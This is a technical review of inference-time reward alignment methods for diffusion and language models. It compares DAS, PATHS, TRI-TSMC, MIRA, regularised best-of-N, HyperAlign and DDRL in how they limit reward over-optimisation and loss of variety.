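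Kim, Kim and Park prove that the weighted particles converge to the tilted distribution as their number grows, provided that the rewards, their gradients and the space of images are bounded. They also prove that tempering never raises a particular upper bound on the sampling error, but the error itself could still increase. Neither result establishes how well the method works with 16 particles.

The DAS experiments also used very low temperatures, 0.01 for the Aesthetic Score and 0.0001 for PickScore, which has a much narrower range. At these settings, one extra point of Aesthetic Score, or 0.01 of PickScore, multiplies an image's odds by $e^{100}$. Near the end of sampling, a particle whose last move was ten times less likely under the base model than under the steered sampler can make up the lost weight by gaining 0.023 points of Aesthetic Score. At such temperatures, the exact tilted distribution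 could lie far from the base model, so the small number of particles and the gradual path they follow must be part of what keeps DAS close to it.

An ablation supports this. Without tempering, DAS over-optimised the Aesthetic Score and scored low on the held-out ImageReward, even with 32 particles. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high scores on both. The two versions have the same final target, so the target alone can't explain the difference.

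### DAS compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same ideal solution as DAS, but it tends to lose variety during training. Training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$, which heavily penalises outputs that the target distribution excludes and only lightly penalises missing some that it includes. Suppose the target contains two equally common kinds of image, and the model learns to produce only one. The divergence is then $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. At $\gamma=0.01$, this lowers the training objective by 0.007 reward points, so there is almost no pressure to recover the missing kind. Lee and colleagues also blame this mode-seeking behaviour for over-optimisation in fine-tuned models.

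Kim, Kim and Park demonstrated the problem on mixtures of normal distributions, where the correct answer is known. Reinforcement learning and backpropagation each missed some of the target's clusters, while samples from reward-gradient steering had low rewards. DAS found every cluster. In a follow-up test, a network trained from scratch also found every cluster when its design included the gradient of the target distribution. The same design failed when training started from the pretrained network, which suggests the starting point contributes to the collapse.

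The main image experiments with DAS used Stable Diffusion v1.5, with either the Aesthetic Score or PickScore as the reward and HPSv2 and ImageReward held out. DAS matched or exceeded the fine-tuned models on the reward used for steering, and kept higher held-out scores and more variety than models fine-tuned for high reward. Adding a KL penalty to the backpropagation method AlignProp did not solve its problems. Most of its runs eventually produced unrecognisable images, so the comparison used checkpoints from before this happened.

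The clearest figures come from an experiment that compared DAS with SEIKO, a fine-tuning method designed for limited reward queries. Each method could query the Aesthetic Score only 1,024 times. Both repeatedly trained a small network to predict the score, added a bonus for uncertain predictions and steered towards a high total. SEIKO did this by backpropagation with a KL penalty, while DAS sampled with four particles. Each method had two versions, which estimated uncertainty differently.

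| Method | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 (held out) | ImageReward (held out) | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO-UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| SEIKO-Bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS-UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| DAS-Bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

The Aesthetic Scores are similar, so weaker optimisation can't easily explain the large gap in ImageReward. This is good evidence that how a method reaches a high reward affects what else it damages. But the evaluation relies on learned scorers, which may share some of the Aesthetic Score's errors.

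DAS also used extra computation well. With 1 to 128 particles and PickScore as the reward, it beat best-of-N and a plain sequential Monte Carlo sampler on PickScore and on held-out HPSv2. But it needs the reward's gradient. For a reward without one, such as JPEG compressibility, DAS has to learn a differentiable substitute from queries, as it did in the experiment against SEIKO.

### Better starting points and better proposals

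According to two papers from May 2026, sequential Monte Carlo often fails to reach the high-reward part of the tilted distribution. One tries to improve where the particles start, and the other tries to improve how they move.

DAS starts its particles from random noise. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) points out that this works badly when only a tiny fraction of starting noises can lead to a good image. If one in 10,000 does, 40 particles have about a 0.4% chance of including one. The paper proves that, when the reward strongly favours a region with prior probability $\varepsilon$, the KL divergence between the ideal starting distribution and ordinary noise grows at least in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of particles needed can grow exponentially with that divergence. Tempering during denoising can't fully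 make up for poor starting noises within a limited number of steps.

Their method, PATHS, searches for good starting noises before the particles begin denoising. It runs four chains of small random changes, each guided by the reward at a different temperature. Hot chains respond weakly to the reward and wander widely. The coldest chain targets the correct distribution, but it easily gets stuck, for instance on a layout that places two of four objects correctly. Every five steps, PATHS considers exchanging the states of neighbouring chains. If the colder chain has temperature $T_i$ and reward $r_i$, and the hotter one has $T_j$ and $r_j$, the probability of a swap is

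$$\min\!\left(1,\ \exp\!\left[\left(\frac1{T_i}-\frac1{T_j}\right)\frac{r_j-r_i}{\gamma}\right]\right)$$

A state with a higher reward always moves to the colder chain. With temperatures of 1 and 2 and $\gamma=0.02$, a state whose reward is 0.05 lower still moves there 29% of the time. The chains need these occasional bad swaps to sample from their intended distributions instead of climbing towards the highest reward.

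Oh and colleagues tested PATHS on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast image model, allowing each method 1,000 reward evaluations. DAS used all of them on 40 particles over 25 denoising steps, while PATHS used half to find starting noises and half to denoise 20 particles. When prompts specified an exact number of objects, and that number was 25 or more, PATHS had a counting error of 1.73, compared with 3.11 for DAS, and a held-out ImageReward of 0.20, compared with −0.33. For smaller numbers, DAS had the lower counting error, 0.90 compared with 0.96. On layouts with four objects, PATHS scored 1.41 on ImageReward and DAS scored 0.86, but on simpler layouts DAS scored slightly higher, 0.88 compared with 0.82.

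The pattern fits the argument that initialisation matters most when good starting points are rare. However, each subset contains only 20 to 30 images, so the small differences may be noise.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, criticise how many samplers move particles between resampling steps. The particles follow the base model, and most may have drifted into low-reward regions by the next resampling. This applies less to DAS, whose moves already use the reward gradient, but that gradient comes from a blurred prediction.

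The TRI-TSMC sampler learns a "twisting function" that estimates $E[e^{r(x_0)/\gamma}\mid x_t]$, the average tilt of all the finished images that a noisy image could become. The correct value $V(x_t)$ uses the logarithm of this same quantity. Estimating it avoids scoring a single image that averages several incompatible pictures. The sampler then uses the function to favour promising moves. With a perfect twisting function, every particle would have the same weight and none would be wasted.

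TRI-TSMC repeatedly runs a set of particles, computes their weights and trains the twisting function to make the heavily weighted paths more likely. Early on, one particle may have nearly all the weight, so the method first evens out the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of one half, weights of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1. The method chooses the power so that the KL divergence from the current sampler stays within a fixed limit, known as a trust region. This limits the size of each update, but the final target is still the tilted distribution.

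Wang and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion v1.5 with ImageReward and compared methods that generated eight images per prompt in total. They used GenEval, which measures whether an image contains what the prompt specifies, as a separate check.

| Method | ImageReward (used for steering) | GenEval | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 0.945 | 0.670 | 0.276 |
| FK-Steering, 8 particles | 0.930 | 0.630 | 0.270 |
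| TRI-TSMC, 2 rounds of 4 | 0.979 | 0.601 | 0.270 |

FK-Steering is a sequential Monte Carlo method that moves its particles with the base model's own steps. TRI-TSMC had the highest ImageReward, but best-of-8 did better on the other two measures. Steering more efficiently towards a reward evidently doesn't guarantee better images by other standards.

The results on text were similar. With a diffusion language model, which fills in a passage over many steps, TRI-TSMC reduced perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text) to 29.8, compared with 36.7 for FK-Steering. Its text was also less varied, with a share of distinct word pairs of 0.774, compared with 0.831 for FK-Steering and 0.919 for the unsteered model. TRI-TSMC had a higher grammar score than FK-Steering, 0.727 compared with 0.393, but its reward included that score and FK-Steering's did not.

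A third approach does not rely on a large population of particles. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) first collects sampling paths from the base model, along with their rewards. It then generates each output by rejection sampling, which proposes candidate steps and accepts them with probabilities chosen to produce the tilted distribution. The computation for collecting paths is mostly one-off, but rejection sampling adds computation to every output.

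### MIRA adds an image penalty to noise optimisation

Staying close to the base model is harder with noise optimisation, because it searches for a single high-reward image. Tang and colleagues' method, DNO, penalises implausible noise. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that constraining the noise does not reliably constrain the image, since two nearly identical noises can produce very different images.

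They support this with examples and a proof for a simple one-dimensional process, $x_{t-1}=\theta x_t+\epsilon_t$, which multiplies its current value by $\theta>1$ and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If two runs of $T$ steps start from $z_1$ and $z_2$, the divergence between their final distributions is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2$$

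When there are many steps, the divergence is close to $(\theta^2-1)(z_1-z_2)^2/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$ and starting points 0.1 apart, it is only 0.001 nats at $\theta=1.1$ but about 50 nats at $\theta=100$, so no single distance between noises is safe for every model.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that noise penalties are fundamentally insufficient, but the proof supports only a narrower claim. For any one value of $\theta$, the divergence still shrinks to zero as the starting points come together, so a strict enough limit on the change in noise would work in this example. In practice, though, nobody knows how sensitive a real image model is at each point, and a limit strict enough for the most sensitive noises might block useful changes elsewhere.

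MIRA instead tries to penalise the divergence between the images produced by the optimised noise $z$ and those produced by the original noise $z_0$. It minimises

$$L=-r+\beta(S_0-S),\qquad S=\sum_t\sigma_t^2\,\|s(x_t)\|^2$$

where $s=\nabla\log p$ is the diffusion model's score function. $S$ adds up the squared lengths of these gradients along the current sampling path, and $S_0$ is the same sum for the original noise. MIRA then adjusts the noise by gradient steps, as DNO does.

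### Whether MIRA's penalty measures divergence

The derivation starts with a valid bound. The divergence between two distributions of finished images can't exceed the divergence between the distributions of the complete paths that produced them, because the paths contain all the information in the images and more. For normally distributed steps with the same variances, the path divergence is

$$\frac12\,E\sum_t\frac{\|\mu_t(z)-\mu_t(z_0)\|^2}{\sigma_t^2}$$

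where $\mu_t(z)$ and $\mu_t(z_0)$ are the two predicted means at each point on the optimised path. This expression is never negative. It is zero only when the predicted means agree.

MIRA's loss replaces it with a difference between two sums of squared lengths, which can be positive or negative. Two unrelated images with the same $S$ have a penalty of zero. If the original image has $S_0=100$ and the optimised one has $S=110$, the penalty at $\beta=0.2$ is −2, which lowers the loss as much as two extra points of reward. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values in their measurements to sampling error, but the formula can produce negative values even without sampling error.

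The algorithm also computes $S_0$ differently from the derivation. The derivation evaluates both terms on the path from the optimised noise, whereas the algorithm computes $S_0$ once, on the path from the original noise, and keeps it fixed. Because $S_0$ is then a constant, its gradient is zero and it can't influence the optimisation. MIRA in effect maximises $r+\beta S$, which has no term involving the original image.

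The penalty is therefore not an upper bound on any divergence. It may still discourage common kinds of damage if those tend to lower $S$, but this has to be tested experimentally.

### MIRA's results

Zhai and colleagues' best evidence on drift comes from CMMD, a separate measure of the distance between two sets of images. They generated 900 reference images with Stable Diffusion v1.5, 20 for each of 45 animal prompts. MIRA's images were at a distance of 0.063 from this set, compared with 0.281 for DNO with its noise penalty. MIRA's images also matched their prompts better, with a CLIP score of 25.96 against 22.96. When the reward favoured darker images, DNO turned an image of a white cat almost completely black, while MIRA kept the cat visible.

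People noticed the difference too. Zhai and colleagues showed pairs of images to 100 volunteers and counted an answer of "neither/both" as half a win for each method.

| Base model | Reward | MIRA's opponent | MIRA's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Aesthetic Score | DNO | 80.30% |
| SDXL | HPSv2 | DNO | 55.75% |
| SDXL-Turbo | HPSv2 | ReNO | 63.35% |

ReNO is a noise-optimisation method for one-step image models. The advantage over DNO was much smaller on SDXL, but the prompts and the reward also changed, so the change of base model may not be the reason.

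MIRA also raised the reward much less than DNO did. On the animal prompts, the base model's average Aesthetic Score was 5.37. In the same five minutes of computation, MIRA raised it to 5.65 and DNO to 9.04. Best-of-50 reached 6.11 in less than two minutes. The 80% win rate shows that people strongly prefer a mild improvement to a heavily over-optimised image, but it doesn't establish that MIRA's penalty works better than stopping DNO when it reaches a similar reward.

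Another test compared MIRA with several sampling methods given the same computing time, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. When the reward was the Aesthetic Score, the only learned reward in the test, MIRA won 57.8% of comparisons with FK-Steering and 53.3% with best-of-50, but only 37.8% with DAS. It beat DAS in 77.8% of comparisons when the reward was darkness and 80% when it was brightness. It also used less memory, about 9 gigabytes compared with 24. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid excessively vibrant, sharpened or entirely black images, all typical signs of over-optimisation. This meant the test partly favoured cautious methods, though DAS still won on the Aesthetic Score.

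### MIRA-DPO handles rewards without gradients

Some rewards provide a score but no direction for improvement. JPEG compressibility is one, because the compression algorithm rounds numbers. For such rewards, MIRA-DPO adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model.

MIRA-DPO starts with two noises and generates an image from each. The reward function picks a winner, $w$, and a loser, $l$. With $D=S_0-S$ for each image, the method minimises

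$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(D_w-D_l)\big)$$

and updates both noises, then generates a new pair and repeats. The reward only decides which image is the winner. The gradient comes entirely from the diffusion model's score functions, so the reward doesn't need one.

This loss is hard to reconcile with the aim of limiting drift. It falls as $D_w$ rises, and MIRA uses $D$ as its measure of distance from the original image, so MIRA-DPO pushes the winner's supposed drift up and the loser's down. In ordinary DPO, the equivalent term measures how much more likely the trained model makes the preferred answer, so increasing it makes sense. In MIRA-DPO, increasing $D_w$ lowers the winner's $S$, whereas the main MIRA loss raises $S$.

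The published examples look better than this analysis suggests. On prompts for a blue pig and a yellow rabbit, maximising compressibility with DNO ended in nearly blank images, while MIRA-DPO's images were still recognisable after 50 steps. These two cases show that MIRA-DPO can avoid an obvious failure, but not which part of the algorithm is responsible.

### Regularised best-of-N for language models

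The same defence is simpler to apply to language models, because they can calculate the probability of any answer they generate. Regularised best-of-N draws N answers as usual, then reduces each answer's reward by a penalty for distance from the base model before choosing one.

The KL version treats each candidate $y$ as a distribution that always produces that answer. Its divergence from the base model is $-\log p_{\text{base}}(y)$, so the method selects the candidate with the highest value of

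$$r(y)+\beta\log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

The method therefore also picks the candidate with the highest probability under the tilted distribution at temperature $\beta$, whereas DAS is designed to sample from the whole distribution. It also counts the base model's probabilities twice, since likely answers are already more common among the N candidates.

The KL penalty usually penalises longer answers more, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −69 and one of 200 tokens has −139. At $\beta=0.01$, the longer answer needs 0.69 more reward to match the shorter one's score. This helps if the reward model overrates long answers, but it also penalises answers that need to be long.

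The Wasserstein version measures distance in meaning instead. The Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of turning one distribution into another. For a single answer $y$, it is simply the average distance from $y$ to the base model's answers, which the other candidates can estimate:

$$r(y)-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d(y,y_i)$$

The distance $d$ can come from sentence embeddings, vectors that are close together for texts with similar meanings. Suppose 15 of 16 answers explain a recipe and the last one praises the user at length. It is far from all the others, so it needs a much higher reward to be selected. The same penalty applies to a correct answer that appears only once among the candidates.

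Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) introduced two versions of regularised best-of-N sampling in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling to Mitigate Reward Hacking for Language Model Alignment*. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for testing language models, regularised selection outperformed ordinary best-of-N, especially when the reward model correlated poorly with the true objective.

In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues later connected this kind of penalty to robust optimisation, which chooses the output with the best worst-case reward over a set of possible scoring errors. Their guarantee applies to a version that selects answers at random from an optimised distribution, and doesn't carry over directly to the original method. They also tried a simpler penalty based only on the answer's length, which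 outperformed the earlier methods in their experiments. At least some of the benefit of staying close to the base model may therefore come from correcting reward models' common tendency to overrate long answers.

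## The case for anchoring to examples people preferred

Staying close to the base model preserves its faults as well as its strengths. Suppose a model draws hands correctly in one image out of a thousand. Restricting it to those images would give a KL divergence from the base model of $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats. Restricting it to an equally rare set of garish images that the reward model overrates would give the same divergence, so a KL penalty would be the same for the improvement and the hack. Developers steer a model because its usual outputs aren't what people want, so it may make more sense to anchor it to outputs that people have chosen.

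HyperAlign (Xie et al., January 2026) applies this idea to image models. It trains a second network to adjust the image model for each prompt, and it includes images that people preferred in the training to counteract reward over-optimisation.

### How HyperAlign adjusts the image model

A hypernetwork is a network that produces weights for another network. HyperAlign's hypernetwork takes the prompt, the current noisy image and the step number, and produces a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small change to the image model's weights. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is $W+BA$, where $B$ has a few columns and $A$ has the same number of rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and the default rank of 4, the adapter has 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The original weights stay frozen, and the sampler adds the adapter to them before it removes noise.

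The first part of the hypernetwork reuses the downsampling layers of the pretrained image model, which already extract useful features from noisy images and prompts. A transformer decoder then attends to these features, and a final linear layer turns the result into adapter weights. The default version for Stable Diffusion v1.5 has about 80 million trainable parameters.

The method has three variants. HyperAlign-S generates a new adapter at every denoising step. HyperAlign-I generates one from the starting noise and uses it throughout. HyperAlign-P generates new adapters at a few key steps and reuses each until the next. To choose those steps, Xie and colleagues measured how much the predicted clean image changes from one step to the next, averaged over 1,000 prompts, and looked for the points where the curve of these changes bends most. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, updating at the chosen steps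 gave an ImageReward score of 0.698, compared with 0.611 for three evenly spaced updates and 0.689 for ten.

All three variants are fast because they don't run the reward model during sampling. On FLUX, a much larger image model, an image takes 15 seconds without steering and 16 to 20 seconds with HyperAlign. The two reward-gradient methods in the same comparison take 240 and 300 seconds.

The adapters respond to the input. Across 200 prompts, they varied most in the early steps, when the broad composition of an image emerges. For a single prompt, they moved steadily further from the first adapter as sampling went on. These results don't show whether the adapters' low rank also restrains reward hacking.

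### The two training losses

The hypernetwork learns from the sum of two losses. The first is the negative reward of the predicted clean image:

$$L_R=-E\big[r(\hat x_0,c)\big]$$

On its own, this loss has the problems already described: early predictions are blurry, and training can exploit errors in the reward model. The second loss draws an image $x_0$ from a set of preferred images, adds noise to it, and compares the adapted model's score function with the correct direction back towards that image:

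$$L_G=E\Big[\eta_t\,\big\|s(x_t,t,c)-\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t\mid x_0)\big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the adapted model's score function and $\eta_t$ sets the weight of each step. Because $x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, the correct direction is $-\epsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. The model's score function is its noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ divided by the same negative factor, so

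$$L_G=E\left[\frac{\eta_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big\|^2\right]$$

This is the ordinary loss for training a diffusion model, applied to images that people preferred. It doesn't use the images they rejected, so a preferred image counts the same whether it beat an excellent image or a terrible one.

The regulariser acts only while the hypernetwork trains. During image generation, the sampler uses no preferred images and computes neither loss. If the hypernetwork produces a harmful adapter for an unusual prompt, nothing corrects it, whereas DAS weighs every particle against the base model during sampling. Changing the reward or the strength of the anchor also requires retraining the hypernetwork. In these respects, HyperAlign is closer to fine-tuning than to most test-time methods.

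### What the data loss penalises

With suitable weights for each step, minimising the diffusion loss on a dataset is equivalent to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, where $q$ is the distribution of the data and $p$ is the model's. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) builds its method on this equivalence. Because a KL divergence averages over its first distribution, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ averages over the data, whereas the usual penalty for leaving the base model, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$, averages over the model's own samples.

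Suppose the preferred images for a prompt, with distribution $q$, are half watercolours and half photographs, but the steered model, with distribution $p$, produces photographs only 1% of the time. Then $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 1.61 nats, and it grows without limit as photographs disappear. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is 0.64 nats and never exceeds 0.69. The data loss therefore puts much more pressure on a model to cover everything that people preferred.

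It puts little pressure on a model to avoid everything else. If a fraction $h$ of the outputs are hacks that look like nothing in the data, and the rest match the data perfectly, the divergence is only $-\log(1-h)$, or 0.11 nats when a tenth of the outputs are hacks. Suppose each hack scores $\Delta$ more than the preferred images, which all score the same, and the training charges $\gamma$ per nat. The best fraction of hacks maximises $h\Delta+\gamma\log(1-h)$, which gives

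$$h=1-\frac{\gamma}{\Delta}\qquad\text{when }\Delta>\gamma$$

With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\Delta=0.2$, half of the outputs would be hacks. Under the tilted distribution at the same $\gamma$, a hack that the base model produces once in a thousand images would make up only 0.7% of outputs. A real network can't add hacks this freely, because the same weights produce all its images. A change that creates hacks will often make the network worse at denoising preferred images, and the data loss can restrain hacking only through this side effect.

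Ye and colleagues argue that the usual KL penalty has a worse weakness in practice. For diffusion models, it compares the noise predictions of the steered model and the base model on noisy images generated by the steered model. As steering continues, these images become less like those the base model was trained on, so its predictions become a poor guide to what is plausible. Small differences at each step can also add up to a large shift. In one of their runs with a strong KL penalty, the measured divergence levelled off, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos as training continued. A data loss avoids these unreliable predictions because its noisy images are made from known clean ones.

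They also found a way to remove the incentive to produce hacks, at least in theory. Their method, DDRL, replaces the plain reward with an exponential and maximises

$$E_{x\sim p}\Big[-e^{-(r(x)-A)/\gamma}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad A=\gamma\log E_{x\sim q}\big[e^{r(x)/\gamma}\big]$$

The derivative of this objective with respect to $p(x)$ is $-e^{-(r(x)-A)/\gamma}+q(x)/p(x)$. It is zero for every image in the data when $p(x)=q(x)\,e^{(r(x)-A)/\gamma}$, where the constant $A$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimum is therefore a tilted distribution built on the data instead of the base model. For an image outside the data, $q(x)$ is zero and the derivative is negative however high the score, so hacks gain no probability.

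However, the algorithm Ye and colleagues tested leaves out the exponential to keep its reward scale comparable with that of other methods, and their proof doesn't cover this simpler version. HyperAlign also adds a plain reward to a data loss, so it lacks the guarantee.

DDRL still has strong experimental results. Ye and colleagues trained video models with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters and collected about 10,000 double-blind votes. They compared DDRL with FlowGRPO, a reinforcement learning method with a KL penalty, and DanceGRPO, which keeps the starting noise fixed instead. In one test with the smaller model, DanceGRPO raised the average reward from 0.408 to 0.715 and DDRL raised it to only 0.604, yet people preferred DDRL's videos by 10.5 percentage points. Across both video models, two reward models and two tasks, people preferred DDRL in all 24 comparisons with the base model and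 the two competitors, by margins of 3.1 to 22.9 points.

Covering the data doesn't guarantee variety once a reward is involved. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, report that language models and chemical models lost diversity with the KL divergence in either direction. Rescaling the rewards so that the target distribution gave substantial probability to every high-reward region countered this loss in both directions. By this account, the shape of the target distribution matters more for variety than the direction of the KL divergence.

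### HyperAlign's results on Stable Diffusion v1.5

Xie and colleagues trained HyperAlign-S with different combinations of reward and preferred images. HPD is the dataset behind HPSv2.

| Reward | Preferred images | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 0.2500 | 0.2745 | 0.111 | 20.66 |
| HPSv2 | None | 0.3128 | 0.2496 | 0.763 | 20.43 |
| None | Pick-a-Pic | 0.2743 | 0.2745 | 0.562 | 20.88 |
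| HPSv2 | Pick-a-Pic | 0.2957 | 0.2851 | 0.773 | 22.01 |
| None | HPD | 0.2551 | 0.2734 | 0.331 | 20.37 |
| HPSv2 | HPD | 0.2833 | 0.2765 | 0.663 | 21.24 |
| PickScore | None | 0.2796 | 0.2498 | 0.645 | 21.45 |
| PickScore | Pick-a-Pic | 0.2842 | 0.2735 | 0.683 | 21.73 |
| PickScore | HPD | 0.2837 | 0.2734 | 0.632 | 21.45 |

Training on the HPSv2 reward alone produced clear over-optimisation. HPSv2 rose the most, but CLIP and PickScore fell below the base model's, and the images looked oversaturated. ImageReward alone would not have revealed the problem, since it rose almost as much as in the best run.

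Adding Pick-a-Pic images to training on the reward reduced the gain in HPSv2 by about a quarter but raised CLIP from 0.2496 to 0.2851. The images alone left CLIP at exactly the base model's level and the reward alone lowered it, but together they raised it above that level, so the result is more than a compromise between the two. With PickScore as the reward, adding the images also raised PickScore, which would be unlikely if they only restrained the reward's influence. The images evidently help the hypernetwork learn something useful as well as keeping it from learning something harmful.

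Replacing Pick-a-Pic with HPD, while keeping HPSv2 as the reward, reduced the improvement in CLIP over the base model from 0.0106 to 0.0020. Xie and colleagues suggest that Pick-a-Pic balances HPSv2, because HPSv2 favours images that match the prompt and Pick-a-Pic favours attractive ones. Another possible reason is that HPSv2 was trained on HPD, so anchoring to the same dataset adds less new information. But combining PickScore with HPD also mixes sources and did not bring the same benefit, and HPD images were also less useful on their own.

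PickScore results are slightly inflated for any version trained on Pick-a-Pic, because PickScore was trained on the same preference data. The rise in CLIP score is better evidence, but only of how well images match their prompts. The GenEval score also rose, from 0.39 to 0.52. Most of the gain came from prompts with two objects and prompts that assign a colour to each object.

The comparisons with other test-time methods are less convincing. In Xie and colleagues' run, DAS scored below the unsteered model on all five scorers, including HPSv2, the reward it was supposed to raise. Using the same image model, Kim, Kim and Park had found that DAS matched or exceeded fine-tuned models on its target reward, so Xie and colleagues may have run it with unsuitable settings.

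### HyperAlign's results on FLUX

The protection was weaker on FLUX. All the steered versions below used HPSv2 as the reward.

| Method | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3072 | 0.2651 | 1.023 | 22.26 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.3527 | 0.2341 | 1.135 | 22.08 |
| MixGRPO | 0.3460 | 0.2499 | 1.240 | 22.25 |
| HyperAlign-I | 0.3529 | 0.2511 | 1.242 | 22.18 |
| HyperAlign-P | 0.3530 | 0.2506 | 1.280 | 22.13 |
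| HyperAlign-S | 0.3611 | 0.2602 | 1.251 | 22.37 |

Anchoring to preferred images did not stop CLIP from falling below the base model's 0.2651 in all three variants of HyperAlign, though the fall was small for HyperAlign-S, which scored 0.2602. PickScore also fell in two of the three. HyperAlign-I still had a CLIP score 0.017 higher than DanceGRPO's at almost the same HPSv2 score. The two methods differ in much more than their regularisers, so the preferred images may not explain that advantage.

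In a separate test of FLUX on GenEval, HyperAlign scored 0.70, DanceGRPO 0.68 and the base model 0.63. For this test, Xie and colleagues added the CLIP score to HyperAlign's reward, and found that images followed their prompts noticeably better than with HPSv2 alone. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that preferred images protect the match between image and prompt.

To examine variety, Xie and colleagues generated several FLUX images from different starting noises for each of several prompts, including a fox cub in a pastel blanket and a teenager in a hat with bear ears. DanceGRPO and MixGRPO produced images that converged on one style, or even on one person's face, while HyperAlign's images stayed varied. This is consistent with the data loss encouraging coverage of many kinds of image, but HyperAlign's adapter also changes with the starting noise, which could help keep outputs different.

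Human judges also favoured HyperAlign over earlier methods. In a study with 100 participants and 100 prompts from HPD, people saw FLUX images from several methods side by side and chose the one they preferred overall, the most visually appealing one and the one that best fitted the prompt. The participants compared complete systems, so the study supports HyperAlign as a whole but gives little evidence of how much anchoring to preferred images contributed.

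*HyperAlign* also includes a comparison with *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), which has a different anchor. *Noise Hypernetworks* trains a hypernetwork to adjust the starting noise, aiming for the base model's tilted distribution. For the comparison, Xie and colleagues adapted HyperAlign to the same fast, one-step image models and used HPSv2 as the reward. On SD-Turbo with one step, HyperAlign scored higher on both HPSv2 (0.3274 compared with 0.3106) and CLIP (0.2596 compared with 0.2547), but both methods were below the base model's CLIP score of 0.2685. On a fast version of FLUX with one step, both methods scored slightly above the base model on CLIP. HyperAlign changes the model's weights, which gives its hypernetwork more freedom than changing the noise, so the result doesn't settle which anchor is better.

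### Whether the preferences themselves matter

None of Xie and colleagues' ablations replaces the preferred images with ordinary ones. Their results show that adding a data loss helps, but any collection of decent images with matching captions could have the same effect. The most informative control would use the losing images from Pick-a-Pic, which have the same prompts as the winners. If these worked as well, the preferences would contribute little.

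Published results make this a real possibility. Ye and colleagues use either the base model's fine-tuning data or synthetic data that the base model generated beforehand, and report that both prevent hacking. Neither requires anyone to compare images. With synthetic data, the target is again the base model's tilted distribution, so the benefit there comes from measuring the distance on fixed data.

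Preferred images can also be worse than what a newer model already produces, since one of two poor images still wins the comparison. *InPO* (2025) reports that training only on the winners from Pick-a-Pic improved Stable Diffusion v1.5 but significantly degraded SDXL, because SDXL's own images were better than those in the dataset. Xie and colleagues ran their ablation on Stable Diffusion v1.5, where Pick-a-Pic is most likely to help. FLUX is newer than SDXL, so the same anchor could pull its images towards the quality of older models, although the FLUX results don't establish that it did.

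Leaving out the losing images discards information as well. *ToPO* (2026) compares a version of SDXL trained only on winners with one trained by Diffusion-DPO, which learns from the difference between winners and losers. The winners-only model scored lower on all five scorers, including ImageReward (0.647 versus 0.934) and HPSv2 (0.2829 versus 0.3005). These were existing models with different training set-ups, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide to how much the losing images help.

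Training on losing images is risky because a model can lower its loss on a pair by becoming much worse at denoising the loser, and the same change may also make it worse at denoising the winner. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) found that, for this reason, models under ordinary preference training gradually drifted towards saturated and distorted images. Its method, which limits harmful updates from the losers, beat Diffusion-DPO in 55% of comparisons, averaged over five scorers. HyperAlign avoids the risk by ignoring the losers, and relies on the reward model for information about what people dislike.

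### A worst-case argument from language models

Research on language models offers a more formal reason to train on preferred examples. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, describe preference training as a game between a model and an adversary. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The model chooses a distribution of answers $p$. The adversary then chooses the reward function $r$ that makes those answers look as bad as possible, while paying a cost for contradicting the recorded preferences:

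$$\max_p\min_r\ \eta\Big(E_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-E_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})\Big)+L(r)$$

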